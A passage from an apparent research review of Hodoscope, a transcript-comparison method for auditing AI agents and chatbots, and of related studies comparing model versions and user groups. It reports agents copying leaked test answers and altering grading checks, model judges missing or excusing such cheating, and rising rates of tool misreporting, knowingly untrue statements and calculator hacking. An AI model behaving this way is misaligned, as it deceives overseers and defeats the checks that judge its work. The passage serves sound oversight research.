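*Average number of actions read up to the first confirmed problem. Shares are of the actions in the group under examination.*

In two of the tests, agents copied answers left in the test environment by mistake. In ImpossibleBench, they altered the checks meant to grade them. The paper gives the problem's share in the SWE-bench test as 2.0%, or 79 of 4,006 actions, but 132 actions met the rule used for scoring. The higher count fits the result for random reading, which took 29 actions on average to find the problem and would have taken about 50 if the share were 2.0%.

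HDBSCAN beat random reading in the first two tests and did much worse in the third. The researchers used it in an unusual way, clustering the other groups' actions and then ranking the target group's actions by how badly they fitted those clusters. They also used the correct answers to pick the best minimum cluster size for each test, which no real auditor could do. The method still struggled because an action can fit badly for many harmless reasons, and HDBSCAN could not separate one-off oddities from a pattern the target group repeated.

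The evidence for comparing groups is weaker than it looks in the table. When Zhong and colleagues left out the subtraction and favoured crowded parts of the target group's own map, the reviewer needed 1, 62 and 4 actions. The comparison therefore made a clear difference only in ImpossibleBench, where results without it varied enormously from run to run.

The measure also assumes that the reviewer recognises the first problem on sight. With Hodoscope's order, the first 20 actions included an average of 5.6 problems in Commit0 but only 1.2 and 1.3 in the other tests, so a reviewer who misjudged one action could easily miss the whole pattern. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers spent less than ten minutes per test in their own reviews and opened at most 12 actions.

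The Commit0 result is the most convincing, because nobody had reported that flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, the scores of five models fell, one of them from 50.0% to 18.8%. The comparison worked even though several models had exploited the flaw, because one model exploited it much more than the others.

### A judge that needed a hint

Having a language model read every action, a seemingly simpler method, can miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the actions that retrieved a leaked answer and asked whether anything was suspicious. It called the action "a routine investigation step", but flagged it at once when they described the known problem. This is a single example, and newer models may do better, but the action does look routine in isolation. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* also reports that model judges often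 accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for cheating.

An auditor can add a pattern found by comparison to a judge's instructions. With six examples from ImpossibleBench, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of the cheating instead of 36%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed its search. An auditor who built a classifier for a newly found hazard would have to check that the examples had not made the classifier worse at finding other hazards.

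### Before and after a model update

Suppose an auditor has chat logs from the four weeks before and the four weeks after a model update. A language model describes what the chatbot did in each reply, leaving out the subject. The auditor then maps the descriptions and subtracts one period's density from the other's. Leaving out the subject probably matters a great deal. In the SWE-bench test, the first problem moved from about 3rd to 31st place when Hodoscope used the raw actions instead of descriptions.

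Such a map doesn't show a hazard that the update leaves unchanged. For example, Williams and colleagues measured unsafe help with self-harm, one of the most serious failures on their list, at 5.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

Changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 show which hazards subtraction would favour.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
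| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 206.8 | +141.8 | 3.2 |
| Presenting facts its reasoning marked as untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 | +54.6 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +24.2 | 3.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 | +19.5 | 2.5 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 | +3.7 | 5.1 |

*Cases per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.*

Support for extremism grew the most proportionally but has the smallest absolute difference. Its rank on a real map would also depend on how tightly the replies clustered, because the same number of replies is denser in a smaller area. Ranking by ratio would favour rare behaviours, but also chance increases, such as from one case to three.

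Harmless changes would be far larger than any of these. If the old model ended 40% of its replies with an offer of further help and the new one 60%, the difference would be 20,000 per 100,000 replies, about 140 times the largest difference in the table. The ranking spreads a reviewer's attention over the map, but the reviewer could still read a long list of changes in tone and formatting before reaching a hazard.

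Users also change between model versions. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that the way 246 WildChat users varied their phrasing changed after they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of subjects per user in donated logs rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared Reddit posts about AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5. The largest immediate increase was in posts about the change of model, a result from which an auditor would learn little.

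Automated traffic can drown out other differences between groups of transcripts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that, after September 2024, WildChat received large bursts of conversations with identical openings of at least 500 characters, apparently sent by programs. Comparing conversations from before and after that date would mostly find these templates.

Even without such changes, the smoothing in step 3 can hide a rare hazard. Hodoscope spreads each item over the map with a width of

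h = 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5)

where σ is the standard deviation of the map and n the number of items in the group. With 100,000 conversations per group, h is about a tenth of σ. If the map is round and evenly filled, most of a conversation's weight then covers about 1% of the area, along with some 1,100 other conversations from each group. Suppose a hazard grows from 10 cases to 30 after the update, all at one spot. Chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about 47 conversations in an area of that size, so the 20 extra cases would not stand out.

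| Conversations per group | Extra hazardous cases | Typical chance difference in the same area |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 95 |

More data reduces the chance differences between groups, but not the real differences that are harmless. The coding tests are weak evidence of how well the method would find rare harms in chatbot conversations, because the rarest problem in them made up 1.1% of actions, about 55 times the share of conversations with explicit suicidal thoughts in de Wynter's sample. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaviour in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

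For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. An auditor should therefore also compare two periods with no update between them, to learn how large an ordinary difference is. Outsiders may not know when an update happened. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined seven providers that offer both a chatbot and direct access for developers, and none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using.

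### Comparing age groups

Comparing teenagers with adults has the same two weaknesses. If 0.02% of conversations in both groups involve suicidal planning, the map shows no difference. If the share is 0.02% among teenagers and 0.01% among adults, it is twice as high among teenagers, but homework might account for 30% of teenagers' conversations and 5% of adults', a difference 2,500 times as large in percentage points.

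*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found much the same pattern in real conversations among adults. The researchers collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also gave their age and gender. They embedded and clustered the conversations, then compared the shares of broad themes between groups. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found the clearest age differences in Brazil, where users aged 18–25 talked more about education than users over 35, and in Pakistan, where the younger group talked more about programming. The only gender difference in these themes that remained after correction was in programming, in Brazil.

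These are plausible and harmless. The study was unlikely to find a rare hazard because it merged 500 small clusters per country into about 50 topics and then into ten themes. But its statistical method is worth copying. Some people contribute hundreds of conversations, so the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling users, not conversations. Otherwise, one prolific user's habits could look like a trait of an entire age group.

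They also compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who was using ChatGPT. Among these users, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, so newcomers cannot account for that rise. An auditor could likewise compare the same users before and after a model update, if the logs had user identifiers.

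Comparing only vulnerable conversations excludes the homework conversations but leaves little data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how AI companions responded to older and younger users in such conversations. Its Character.AI data covered 15 older and 17 younger users, and some of its comparisons had fewer than the required 20 turns in one group. Similarly, Moore and colleagues could not compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o because their 19 logs contained too little GPT-5 material.

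### Removing harmless differences first

Giving both models the same prompts removes differences between users. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with 1,000 chat prompts. It used a neural network that breaks text into many features, calculated the share of each model's answers that contained each feature, and subtracted the shares. The method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the answers, and at lower cost. It needs no two-dimensional map, so rare features don't get blurred into their neighbours. However, the subtraction still hides any feature that is equally common in both models' answers.

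Williams and colleagues also held real users' messages fixed, and their automated audit of the new replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They audited for misbehaviour directly, so they didn't have to work through every difference in style.

Another OpenAI project, Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), compared models after screening for faults. It used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, and cluster the faults. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. The judging models, which weren't told what to expect, found that GPT-5's faults concerned tone more often than GPT-4o's did, and that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements.

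Of these studies, this one comes closest to searching for unnamed hazards by comparing groups of real conversations. Because it compared faults, most harmless differences had already dropped out. However, users or OpenAI had already noticed the published differences between models, so they are a good check on the method but not a discovery. The screen also depends on users becoming unhappy, so it could miss many conversations like those in Anthropic's disempowerment study that users rated highly despite coming away with false beliefs.
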